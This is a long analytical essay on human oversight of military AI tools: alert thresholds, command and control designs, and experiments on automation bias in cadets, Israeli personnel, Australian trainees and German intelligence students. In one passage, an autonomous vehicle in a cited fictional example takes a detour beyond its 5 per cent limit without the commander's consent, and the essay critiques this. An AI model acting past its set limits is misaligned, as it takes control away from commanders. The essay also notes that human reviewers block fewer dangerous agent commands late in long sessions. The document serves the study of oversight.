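The stricter threshold improves precision and shortens review time, but the program then misses 25 vehicles instead of 10. The original threshold finds those 15 vehicles but produces 396 more false alerts. That is 26.4 needless reviews, or about 53 minutes of an analyst's time, for each additional vehicle found. If the commander thinks that finding one more vehicle is worth more than that time, the original threshold is better. The formula gives the same answer, since only about 3.6 per cent of the 411 extra alerts are real, which is above *c* / (*c* + *m*) only if *m* is more than 26.4 times *c*.

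The answer depends on what the brigade is looking for. If the program misses vehicles independently of one another, the stricter threshold would still reveal about eight of eleven bridging vehicles, enough to show that they are gathering. Even one missile launcher is dangerous, so the commander might accept hundreds of false alerts to find one. For target selection, *c* has to include the risk that a reviewer accepts a false alert and people die as a result, in addition to the two minutes of work.

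The choice of threshold also depends on staffing. If the brigade has one analyst for about six hours a day, the original threshold leaves about 36 seconds per alert. If reviews this short have the effect assumed earlier for a 20-second review, 81 real vehicles and 198 false ones pass review. With the stricter threshold and a careful review, about 68 real vehicles and 10 false ones pass. The original threshold might therefore be reasonable for a brigade with three analysts, but a brigade with one should avoid it.

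A good threshold can also go out of date. If most of the battalion leaves and only ten vehicles remain among the 10,000 objects, the original threshold finds on average 1.5 more vehicles than the stricter one but raises about 400 more false alerts, or some 266 needless reviews for each extra vehicle found. The commander would therefore do better to state how many needless reviews are acceptable to avoid missing one vehicle, and have the staff recalculate the threshold as the situation changes.

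### Comparing and combining the designs

| | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop | Human-in-command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of control | Each output | The running system | Whether, where and within what limits people use the system |
| Timing | Before each output takes effect | During operation | Before use, and again when conditions change |
| Information needed | The evidence behind the output, and preferably a separate source | Live signs of a malfunction | Error rates in local conditions, workload, and the cost of each kind of error |
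| Typical failure | Routine approval | Noticing too late | Limits that exist only on paper |
| Evidence of compliance | A record of each decision, the evidence opened and the time taken | A log of warnings and interventions | A dated order, test results, and a record of changes and suspensions |

A unit can combine these forms of oversight. The river brigade's commander could set limits on the program's use, let it update a map of ordinary lorries while a duty officer monitors it, and require an analyst to review every supposed bridging vehicle. The commander's authority includes deciding which outputs need individual review.

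In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose a combination of this kind. Both are researchers at the US National Defense University, writing in their own names. They want mandatory human-in-the-loop checkpoints wherever a decision crosses a defined escalation threshold, and auditable decision logs. High-risk missions would have more human involvement, while urgent ones could run with more autonomy and additional safeguards.

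One framework has five levels of autonomy. Assistive AI gathers data and makes recommendations, which people must interpret and validate. Advisory AI ranks options, so people must also question its assumptions. Under supervisory autonomy, the system carries out limited tasks, and people can intervene at fixed points. Under conditional autonomy, it selects and acts within defined missions, and people exercise authority mainly through design and authorisation. At the highest level, it directs itself in complex environments, so institutions must control it through testing before deployment and limits in doctrine.

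Most tools analysts use belong to the first two levels. Annett and Giordano warn that even at these levels, a system that ranks options can shape how people see a problem before they start to deliberate.

### Deciding early or approving late

Annett and Giordano argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that by the time a person approves or vetoes a strike, algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving only a narrow set of options. Requiring approval for every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive, so they want to build the commander's intent into the software from the start. The same problem arises in intelligence analysis, as when the planning software left out the adversary's real crossing site.

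In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, management professor Michael Santoro imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and little else is known. Soldiers who see such a van have to judge it by its movements, the timing and its distance from known threats. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and that intuition under stress is a poor reason to override it. He also thinks an exhausted operator will do no better than a model in a novel situation, which is his answer to the objection that combat is too unpredictable for any model.

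Santoro concludes that armed forces should decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, guided by doctrine, law and political accountability. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, instead of second-guessing its individual decisions.

He is right about the costs, since two analysts on the same shift shouldn't use different values of *m*. But the threshold rule also needs *p*, which depends on the van, and relevant information may arrive long after the designers have finished. Santoro's criticism applies to an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". The analyst with the contractor's parking list had more information than the detector and could use it to reject 40 false alerts. Engineers could add such lists to the program, but probably not within an hour of an informant providing one.

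A person who sees a strange case can also ask for another satellite pass, while a simple detector will only score it. Santoro's argument relies heavily on time pressure, but a brigade watching for a crossing within three days often has a few hours to check.

Early limits can therefore replace much of the review done by people who look at the same picture as the program and have no time to check anything else. They are a poor substitute for a reviewer who has another source and time to use it.

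### Meaningful human command

In an April 2026 paper on robots, Hepworth and colleagues argue that armed forces should aim for "meaningful human command" instead of meaningful human control. They take control to mean direct oversight of a system's actions, with the ability to intervene. That can require a continuous radio link, which an adversary can jam, and it gives up some of the speed that autonomy offers. Under meaningful human command, a machine acts by itself within the bounds of a commander's intent. The same kind of delegation could apply to software agents that search and summarise intelligence.

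The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed "advance control directives" modelled on the advance directives patients write for their future care. A commander would specify beforehand what a system may do in a range of situations. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command instead, though they accept that only part of it transfers to machines. A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine cannot return that trust. Shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative carry over only in some contexts.

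They illustrate the idea with a fictional example. A soldier needs surgery, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. An autonomous ground vehicle offers the commander a fast, exposed route, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander chooses the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure to detection rises above the normal limit, and must notify the commander with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time.

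The vehicle first slows down because it is raising dust. This adds 2 to 3 per cent, so it continues and informs the commander. Then it meets a fallen tree, and a detour would add 7 per cent. It sends a message that doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it when the news arrives partway through.

Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success for "disciplined initiative", meaning independent action in pursuit of the commander's aim. One could also say that the 5 per cent limit failed the first time it mattered. The order didn't specify what the vehicle should do if it got no answer, and every limit that requires someone's consent needs such a default. Carrying on was sensible with a wounded soldier aboard, but it would be a bad general rule for intelligence. If an agent that drafts assessments can't reach a reviewer, the commander might want it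 to hold ordinary judgements but send urgent warnings marked "unreviewed".

The paper is also weak on who answers for mistakes. It points out that a chain of responsibility always exists because people always decide to deploy a system, but it places accountability on the military unit as a whole. It doesn't specify which member of the unit should have noticed a bad limit.

### Command built into software

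Annett and Giordano's proposal, Synthesized Command and Control or SYNTHComm, would put more of the commander's authority into the software itself. They describe a system's behaviour as a spectrum, like the low and high notes in a piece of music. The low frequencies are things that change slowly, such as policy and the commander's intent, and the high ones are quick reactions to local events. If *A*(*f*) is the system's activity at frequency *f* and *W*(*f*) is the weight given to it, the behaviour that results is

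*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*).

A weight of 1 leaves an activity unchanged, and a weight near 0 suppresses it. In the brigade's case, watching for a crossing would be a low-frequency aim, and pointing a camera at each passing convoy would be a high-frequency reaction. The commander could lower the weight on such reactions so that the camera doesn't follow every convoy.

This scheme is still closer to a metaphor than a design. The Breaking Defense essay gives no method for measuring the frequency of a decision or choosing the weights, and reports no trial. Its text defines *S*(*f*) as the system's actual behaviour, but a caption defines it as supervisory constraints. Some orders also don't fit the scheme. "Do not use the detector in the town" is a prohibition, so turning the activity down by 80 per cent would not obey it.

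The May essay is also hard to reconcile with the April one. In April, Annett and Giordano wanted compulsory checkpoints at which a person decides, but in May they placed authority mainly in how people design and adjust the system beforehand, rather than in decisions made as events unfold. The April approach would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a person made a decision at a checkpoint. Checking whether a set of weights reflects what a commander meant would be much harder.

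### When authority is only nominal

Moving authority away from individual outputs creates a risk that nobody exercises it. In the first part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano themselves warn that authority can spread among designers, commanders and operators until it is unclear who caused an outcome. They also describe a feedback loop in which commanders judge their results using the same data systems that informed their decisions. Suppose the brigade shells the depot and the detector then finds no bridging vehicles there. The staff may record a success, although the battalion has moved the vehicles under nets that the detector can't see through.

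In a related criticism, Green (2022, quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić) argues that people are unable to perform the oversight that policies expect of them, so these policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. Green wants oversight to come mainly from institutions instead. That supports moving some decisions above the individual reviewer, but a commander's signature can also lend false legitimacy. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that more oversight of the technology itself will not prevent misuse. It calls for changes to command structures and training so that commanders know enough to challenge their AI systems.

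Suppose a supplier delivers the detector with a default threshold and the brigade's commander signs a form approving it. The form gives the brigade a human in command formally. An inspector could test whether the commander exercised that authority by asking how many vehicles the program misses at that threshold and how many hours of review a lower one would require. A commander who doesn't know has approved the supplier's choice without weighing missed vehicles against review time.

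The inspector should also ask where the commander's figures come from. If they come only from alerts that analysts have confirmed, they don't cover the vehicles that the program never flagged. The weekly test on known vehicles and the random checks of unflagged objects would provide some information about those vehicles.

The power to suspend the system can be nominal too. If the brigade has reassigned everyone who used to count vehicles by eye, switching off a bad detector leaves it with no count, and the commander will be tempted to keep the detector running. To be able to suspend it credibly, the commander needs some analysts who still practise the manual method, and has to set aside staff time for this even while the detector works well.

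None of this can be done in the ninety seconds that The Cove describes. A commander who waits until a target recommendation arrives to ask about the system's errors can do little except approve or refuse the recommendation.

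## Whether soldiers follow a machine's recommendation

The brigade's commander can test the detector on known vehicles to learn how often it is wrong, but not how often analysts will accept its errors. The earlier calculations used assumed rates, with a careful reviewer accepting 10 per cent of false alerts and a hasty one 40 per cent. Researchers have begun to measure such rates in people with military training, and their results seem to conflict, partly because the teams measured different things. American cadets seldom took wrong advice from an AI, Israeli personnel preferred human intelligence officers to software, and Australian trainees seemed to ignore the software.

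### Measuring reliance

In one common experiment, a person answers a question alone, receives advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. The researchers decide at random whether the advice is right. If they used a real detector's advice, it would mostly be right on clear pictures, which people also get right by themselves, so the researchers couldn't tell whether people had followed the advice or already agreed with it.

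When a question has only two possible answers, advice that contradicts the first answer leads to one of four outcomes.

| First answer | Advice | The person switches | The person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Follows wrong advice (automation bias) | Correctly rejects the advice |
| Wrong | Right | Correctly uses the advice | Rejects right advice (algorithm aversion) |

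If the advice matches a person's first answer, keeping that answer reveals almost nothing about reliance, because the person would have given it anyway. Calibrated reliance requires low rates of both following wrong advice and rejecting right advice. Neither rate means much alone, because someone who never changes an answer follows no wrong advice but also rejects all the right advice that would have helped.

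The rates also depend heavily on what the researchers divide by. Suppose the brigade's chief of intelligence tests an analyst on 200 pictures, each showing either a bridging vehicle or a crane lorry. On the 100 pictures with wrong advice, the analyst starts with the right answer on 80 and changes it on eight of those. On the 100 with right advice, the analyst starts with the wrong answer on 20 and keeps it on ten of those. When the advice contradicts the first answer, the analyst therefore follows wrong advice 10 per cent of the time (eight of 80) and rejects right advice 50 per cent of the time (ten of 20).

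If the chief divides the eight errors by all 200 pictures, the rate falls from 10 to 4 per cent, although half of those pictures had no wrong advice to follow. The chief might also count as aversion every picture on which the advice was right and the analyst didn't switch. That adds the 80 pictures on which the analyst was right from the start, raising the count from ten to 90, or 45 per cent of the 200. The chief could therefore report either 10 and 50 per cent or 4 and 45 per cent for the same behaviour.

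### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave a test of this kind to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The director of a compulsory international relations course had emailed 529 cadets to ask for volunteers, and offered a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's points for taking part.

The comparison group came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. That study found that automation bias varied with knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. To compare this group with the cadets, the researchers kept only the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

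Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary from the wing's taper and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They first did five untimed practice rounds, and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then did ten scored rounds, five easier and five harder, with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

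After their first answer, participants usually received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst. The researchers described the source either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested, and the recommendation was right or wrong at random. These three variations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants heard that their team couldn't reach them and moved on without a chance to revise their answer.

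Kahn and colleagues saw reasons the cadets might do better or worse than the public. Officers who must decide quickly might rely too much on a machine, especially if they know little about its limits. But cadets study military technology and expect to use it in combat, which gives them a reason to learn where it fails. Either way, the researchers expected the cadets to show less algorithm aversion than the public.

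In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the aircraft could settle the answer, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent) and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). The researchers classed 229 of the cadets' trials in these rounds (44.4 per cent) and 718 of the public's (45.1 per cent) as algorithm aversion. They concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public but just as averse to the algorithm.

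### What the West Point percentages count

The cadets' 3.9 and 44.4 per cent look much like the chief's 4 and 45 per cent, probably for the same reason.

Half the scored rounds were easier and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so the 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier trials with AI advice, and the 702 members of the public about 1,560. The reported totals are close to those numbers. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked for advice that contradicted the first answer, but restricting the totals to those cases would have left roughly 260 trials for the cadets and 780 for the public. This is because advice that is right half the time at random contradicts about half of anyone's first answers, regardless of skill.

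The rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent therefore appear to include trials with right advice, where nobody could make this error. A separate regression covers only the 870 trials with wrong advice and adjusts for practice scores, knowledge of AI, views of AI, age and sex. It predicts error rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). Halving the trial totals gives nearly the same result, since 20 of 258 is 7.8 per cent and 143 of 796 is 18.0 per cent. The public still has the higher rate, but both rates are about twice the headline figures.

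A more serious problem is that the aversion figures almost certainly include trials in which cadets gave the right answer, received advice that agreed with it and had no reason to change it. The study counts 229 of the about 258 trials with correct advice as aversion. If the cadets had initially disagreed with the advice in all 229, their first answers would have been wrong in at least 89 per cent of the trials with correct advice, even though these were the easier rounds of a task on which they had scored 77 per cent in practice.

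The rates can be roughly corrected by assuming that first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as during practice, when 77 per cent of the cadets' answers and 52 per cent of the public's were right. The cadets would then have rejected correct advice in about 30 of 59 real disagreements (51 per cent), and the public in about 304 of 382 (80 per cent). The published rates show no such difference. But the estimate is fragile because the time limit probably made first answers less accurate. If only 60 per cent of the cadets' first answers were right, their rejection rate would be about 72 per cent. The cadets may well have been less averse to the machine's advice than the public, as the researchers predicted, but finding out would require a recount of the individual trials.

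Some of the remaining aversion may have nothing to do with algorithms. Cadets switched their answers in 6.5 per cent of trials with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. (The study's summary tables give higher overall switching rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, so the rates are less certain than the comparison between AI and human advice.) People who keep their first answer equally often whether a colleague or a machine disagrees may just be confident in it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate this confidence from distrust of the system.

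The brigade's commander also needs to know the share of wrong outputs that get past the analyst, including those where the analyst had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Based on their accuracy in practice, the cadets would have initially agreed with the wrong advice in about 59 of the 258 trials that contained it, and they switched to it in another 20. If nobody who initially agreed changed their mind, about 31 per cent of the wrong labels got through. Only the 20 switches count as automation bias, but the other wrong labels that got through would also end up on the brigade's map.

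### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped the cadets, though they say they can't prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and these cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on an index of AI knowledge. But in the regression, neither background in AI nor practice scores significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. The only significant predictor was being a West Point cadet, which could reflect military training but could equally reflect anything else that set the cadets apart.

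The groups also differed in other ways. The researchers matched them on age and university attendance, but compared cadets at an American academy with young people from nine countries, and the listed controls don't include nationality. The cadets were also answering a request from their own course director.

The public took the survey three years before the cadets, when most people had not yet used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology and the average person's understanding of AI has changed only slightly. But they accept that the gap explains part of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. Testing a new sample of American students in the same month as a new group of cadets would remove both problems.

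The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance with two possible answers. This also affects how to interpret their switching, because people who are guessing have good reason to take advice from a source that has supposedly had extensive testing. The advice in this experiment was no better than chance either, but the participants had no way of knowing that.

The same problem affects what may be the cadets' most encouraging result. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the source was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. The public switched in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' result as a sign of properly calibrated trust, and the cadets did respond sensibly to what they had been told. But the researchers varied the description independently of the advice, so the "tested" source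 was no more accurate than the other. An analyst who responds to a supplier's claims in the same way will be well calibrated only if the claims are true.

### Why surveys of trust are not enough

In the West Point study, participants' answers about whether they trusted AI were a poor guide to what they did, although asking soldiers would be much cheaper than running an experiment. On the study's overall trust index, which runs from 0 to 1, cadets scored slightly higher than the public (0.61 against 0.59), but they followed the AI's wrong advice less than half as often.

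Cadets viewed AI more favorably than the public on some questions and less favorably on others. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, while the public agreed by a margin of 26.6 points. Cadets were also more likely to call AI dangerous, but they were more likely to find it exciting and much less likely to find it sinister. Based on the questionnaire alone, one could have predicted either more or less reliance among cadets, depending on the question chosen. In the regression, people's views of AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice.

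Paul Lushenko has surveyed US military personnel and, with Robert Sparrow, US cadets. One of these studies was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical cases whose features the researcher varies at random. According to Kahn and colleagues, some of the military respondents trusted AI in theory but took a conservative view of how armed forces should use and oversee it. Surveys like these can help an army learn which systems its soldiers would accept, but they can't show whether a soldier who wants strict oversight would give up a correct answer when a machine's recommendation contradicts it.

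### Approving strikes in Israel

Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross asked Israeli military personnel to decide about strikes, whereas the West Point cadets had only to name an aircraft. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, the researchers replicated the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 participants. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes simulated decisions in which either an AI or human analysts provide intelligence about a target for participants to assess.

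Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, which Shereshevsky thinks legal and ethical scholars have too readily assumed. He also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

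The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls the preference for human intelligence "algorithmic aversion". The Israeli result compares approval rates for two sources, which doesn't show whether rejecting a recommendation was a mistake. The West Point researchers could tell, because each aircraft had a correct identification. If half the recommended targets were civilians, the group that approved fewer strikes would have made fewer serious mistakes, and "aversion" would be a poor description of its caution.

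The finding of no automation bias means only that participants did not defer to the AI more than to human officers. They might still have deferred to both too much. An approving officer who signed off on everything would also show no difference between human and AI intelligence. To rule that out, researchers would have to include recommendations they knew to be wrong and count how many of these the participants approved.

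Still, the finding counts against the common fear that people treat a computer's recommendation as more objective than a person's, since approvals were lower for the AI. Responsibility may be part of the reason, because an officer who acts on a colleague's assessment can question the colleague and share the blame if it proves wrong. The published summaries include no test of this explanation, but it would fit the larger gap in approvals at high levels of collateral damage.

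### Whether explanations help

According to the abstract, adding "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations of the recommendations. A commenter on the Schneier post describes these features as three points of source data in each strike scenario.

Approval rates can converge without decisions getting better. An explanation should raise approval of right recommendations more than approval of wrong ones. In an invented example, officers approve 60 per cent of right recommendations and 20 per cent of wrong ones. By the earlier odds calculation, their approval triples the odds that a target is real. If an explanation raises those rates to 80 and 40 per cent, officers look less averse to the machine's recommendations, but their approval only doubles the odds.

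Explanations could plausibly lead people to trust a wrong recommendation, because they often come from the same data as the recommendation. If the system has linked a phone to the wrong man, a list of that phone's calls will look like support for the error. Kahn and colleagues conclude from a review by Romeo and Conti that simplistic explanations and cognitively demanding ones can both make misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who know little about AI. Designs that make people verify the output themselves work better.

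A monograph from the National Intelligence University (2023) offers some evidence in favour of explanations. In a controlled study of people working with an AI agent, experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when the agent's recommendations were more explainable. Yet people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Self-described non-experts were significantly more likely to accept the agent's recommendations when it presented them differently each time, and a survey afterwards suggested that this was a conscious choice. The recommendations they accepted were for user-interface settings, where a mistake does little harm. The professionals' results are more useful here because they show that people can use a system well without liking it.

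### Labels on a gunner's screen in Australia

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes a simulation that measured behaviour more directly. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near the team. For each clip, they could click the mouse to shoot or let the clip run out.

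In one series of clips, the stranger wore military or civilian clothing and carried a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman carried a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and labels imitating the output of an object-recognition program, which were sometimes wrong. The rules of engagement allowed participants to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent, so each clip had a correct decision.

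It made no statistically significant difference whether the labels were right, wrong or absent. The researchers suggest that some participants may have disregarded the labels because they had been told the labels could be inaccurate. Their other explanations are that people tend to prefer their own senses to second-hand information, and familiar methods to new ones. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report on the project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which operators feel confident about what they see.

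That confidence was not always justified. If the statistical model's published coefficients are ordinary logit coefficients, they imply that participants viewing the higher-resolution clips of the first series made the correct decision about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when it was a camera. Most would therefore have shot a person holding a camera. An accurate label should have been most useful in the camera clips, but the model estimates only the average effect of labels across all the clips in a group, so it could conceal a benefit limited to those clips.

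In the higher-resolution clips of the second series, participants were right about 95 per cent of the time on average, so the labels could do little to improve accuracy. The estimates are also imprecise. For accurate labels in that group, the coefficient is 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39. That is compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter in the odds of a correct decision to more than a tripling, measured against the average for all label conditions. With 81 participants, the experiment can rule out that trainees obeyed the labels blindly, but it can't establish that the labels had no effect.

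### Why the results differ

The studies' results probably differ partly because participants could see different amounts for themselves. The Australian trainees watched the stranger directly and had little need for a label, while the cadets saw the aircraft for a few seconds and sometimes changed their answer. An analyst looking at a fused picture from MetaConstellation or Maven may see only symbols on a map, with the original images and intercepts several clicks away. That analyst would presumably rely on the system more. The harder West Point rounds, which hid one feature, come closest to that situation, but Kahn and colleagues left them out of their analysis of automation bias because participants could not have checked the advice.

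The Israeli participants were most reluctant to act on the AI's information when many civilians might die. Counting vehicles in a depot doesn't feel as serious, even if the count later helps someone choose a target. People might therefore scrutinise a strike recommendation but not the routine label it depends on. If so, the commander should put the strongest checks on the labels that can reach a target list, including those that look trivial to an analyst at first.

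Participants had also heard different things about the software. The Australians were warned that labels could be wrong, and the cadets read that the source was either well tested or still in testing. A commander controls what analysts are told about a system. The cadets' response to the description suggests that an honest statement of local error rates could change how analysts treat an alert, although neither study gave participants an error rate.

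The cadets in the West Point experiment had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The experiment therefore measured reliance under unusually good conditions, and analysts who see the machine's label first may follow it more often.

### From experiments to working analysts

Most cadets will never be image analysts. Working analysts know their subject better and might catch more errors, but they also work longer shifts and have less reason to be alert. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and contained ten scored rounds, whereas the brigade's analyst might face 240 alerts in a day. In Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands late in a long session than at the start, and a short survey can't measure that kind of decline.

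The accuracy of the advice is a bigger difference. The advice at West Point was wrong half the time, which no army would tolerate in a working system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. A better detector makes fewer mistakes, but its users may catch a smaller share of them. The 8.3 per cent measured among cadets could therefore be too low for analysts who have worked with a good detector for months.

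The Israeli participants were military personnel, and the replica resembled the real system more closely than a survey about aircraft does. But another reader of the Schneier post pointed out that people may be more careful when they know researchers will study their decisions. The experiments also tested individuals, while soldiers work under orders. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures might instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst who obeyed would make the same errors as a biased one, and the remedy would be to change the procedure.

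None of these studies measured errors of omission. In the West Point condition without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the researchers couldn't see whether people become less watchful when a system gives no alert. This is a serious gap for the river brigade, since ten of its 100 vehicles never trigger an alert. In a fairly simple test, one group of analysts would search pictures with the detector running, and another would search the same pictures without it. Some of the pictures would contain vehicles that the detector is known to miss. If the first group found fewer of those vehicles, the absence of alerts would be the likely reason.

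International guidance addresses automation bias more than aversion. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI under which states should train personnel to reduce automation bias. A May 2025 draft text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons also includes a call for measures against it. Kahn and colleagues link this emphasis partly to people's tendency to blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction. They cite the Vincennes as a reminder of the danger of aversion, but wrongly state that Aegis had identified Flight 655 as an airliner.

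A brigade could measure its own analysts' error rates instead of relying on rates measured in cadets. It could plant wrong labels among its ordinary alerts, after warning analysts that it does so, and remove them before anything leaves the unit. By the usual statistical formula, reliably telling a 10 per cent acceptance rate for wrong labels from a 20 per cent one takes about 200 wrong labels in each group or period compared. At five a day, each measurement would take 40 days. The unit should also record how often analysts reject correct labels over the same period, because analysts who have learned to expect planted errors could accept fewer wrong labels just by rejecting more labels of every kind.

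## How AI tools change an analyst's assessment

The cadets, officers and trainees in those experiments judged one recommendation at a time. An analyst using a language model more often asks a question, reads the passages the system finds, and perhaps has it draft a paragraph. Even when the system makes no recommendation, it influences which reports the analyst reads and which explanations come to mind.

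Suppose the river brigade's analyst asks an AI tool to summarise the week's reports. The staff first put the chance of a crossing at 20 per cent, then raised it to about 27 per cent when bridging vehicles gathered. Another report says that clear satellite images of the fuel dump showed no lorries. If lorries are absent before 20 per cent of crossings, but in 80 per cent of periods when no crossing follows, this report divides the odds of a crossing by four and lowers the chance to about 9 per cent. (The figures are invented, and the calculation treats the two signs as independent.) If the summary leaves out the fuel dump report, it could be accurate and still leave the analyst with an estimate of 27 per cent, three times too high.

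### The Munich experiment

At the German armed forces' university in Munich, Nitzl and colleagues tested whether AI search and summaries improve assessments. Their 29 participants were soldiers aged 20 to 33 on a master's course in intelligence. Fourteen, chosen at random, used deepCOM with its AI functions. The other 15 used the same screen with keyword search, the first words of each paragraph instead of a summary, and no automatic tags.

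Both groups worked from 50 news articles, all containing the words "Syria" and "poison gas". About a third dealt directly with the attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, where sarin killed at least 86 people on 4 April 2017. Another third mentioned it in passing, and the rest were unrelated. The accounts also conflicted, with Western governments saying that the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, and Syria, Russia and Iran saying that conventional bombs had hit an insurgent store of it.

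Participants had 25 minutes to answer 21 questions for a commander, with at least one source for each answer. They then had five minutes to rate 19 propositions on NATO's scales for probability and confidence. Seven experienced analysts did the same work without AI or a time limit, taking 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. The researchers treated the experts' answers as correct.

The AI group averaged 18.2 points on the questions, compared with 11.5 for the control group. With so few participants, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points. The AI group's probabilities were also closer to the experts', but its members were no more confident in their judgments than the control group. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that participants in both groups knew they hadn't had time to examine every source, which would make their caution sensible.

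The experiment didn't measure speed separately. The researchers also infer that AI can save time, because the AI group took half an hour to do work that took the experts nearly four hours, but the control group stopped after half an hour too, and the experts had no reason to hurry. Participants who used the AI thought it would speed up analysis.

### Factual and argumentative questions

The clearest gains came on questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the town and how many people were injured. The AI group had no significant advantage on tasks requiring longer, more argumentative answers, such as how each side explained the release of the gas. In its announcement of the result, *New paper on the use of AI in military intelligence* (2025), the university's Center for Intelligence and Security Studies (CISS) limits the benefit to factual information and leaves ambiguous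 or contradictory information to the analyst.

That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The researchers first grouped the tasks by how significant the AI group's advantage was, then looked for what the tasks in each group had in common. The AI group also averaged higher on the argumentative tasks. On the task about how the gas escaped, it scored 1.7 points against 1.0, but individual scores varied too much for a sample of 29 people to show whether the difference was real. Two of the three argumentative tasks also came late in the list, when both groups were running out of time. A larger experiment with the questions in random order might find a gain on argumentative tasks too.

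The scoring makes argumentative answers harder to judge. Participants received no credit for noticing something the experts had missed. Some propositions concerned American intentions or Russia's next move, so a rating close to the experts' could still be wrong.

### Questions whose right answer is "none"

Two of the 21 questions were trick questions. One asked which other nations joined the American air strike after the gas attack, and the right answer was "none". The other asked what pointed to a conventional explosion with no gas release, and the right answer was "nothing". The AI search got both wrong. Nitzl and colleagues explain that the language model always found a passage in the articles that could seem to answer the question.

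Both questions presuppose that there is something to find. An article listing the countries that welcomed the strike resembles an answer to the first, and an article about conventional bombs resembles an answer to the second, although gas escapes even in the Russian account. The brigade's analyst could have the same problem with the question "Where are the battalion's fuel lorries?" If the reports mention none, a search of this kind might return a passage about lorries in another town. The analyst would then mistake that passage for a sign of a crossing and miss that the absence of fuel lorries from the reports is evidence against one.

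A keyword search can return the same misleading passage, but the reader still has to decide whether it answers the question. DeepCOM supplied an answer with a reference attached. The rules of the experiment may have added to the pressure to accept that answer, since participants had to cite a source for every answer and it is hard to cite one showing that no information exists.

The wrong answers apparently did not leave the AI group worse off, since it outscored the control group on every question except one. That question was about Germany's reaction to the air strike, if the researchers numbered the questions in the order they list them. This may be because some members of the AI group read enough to doubt the search, or because fewer members of the control group reached the second trap, which came near the end.

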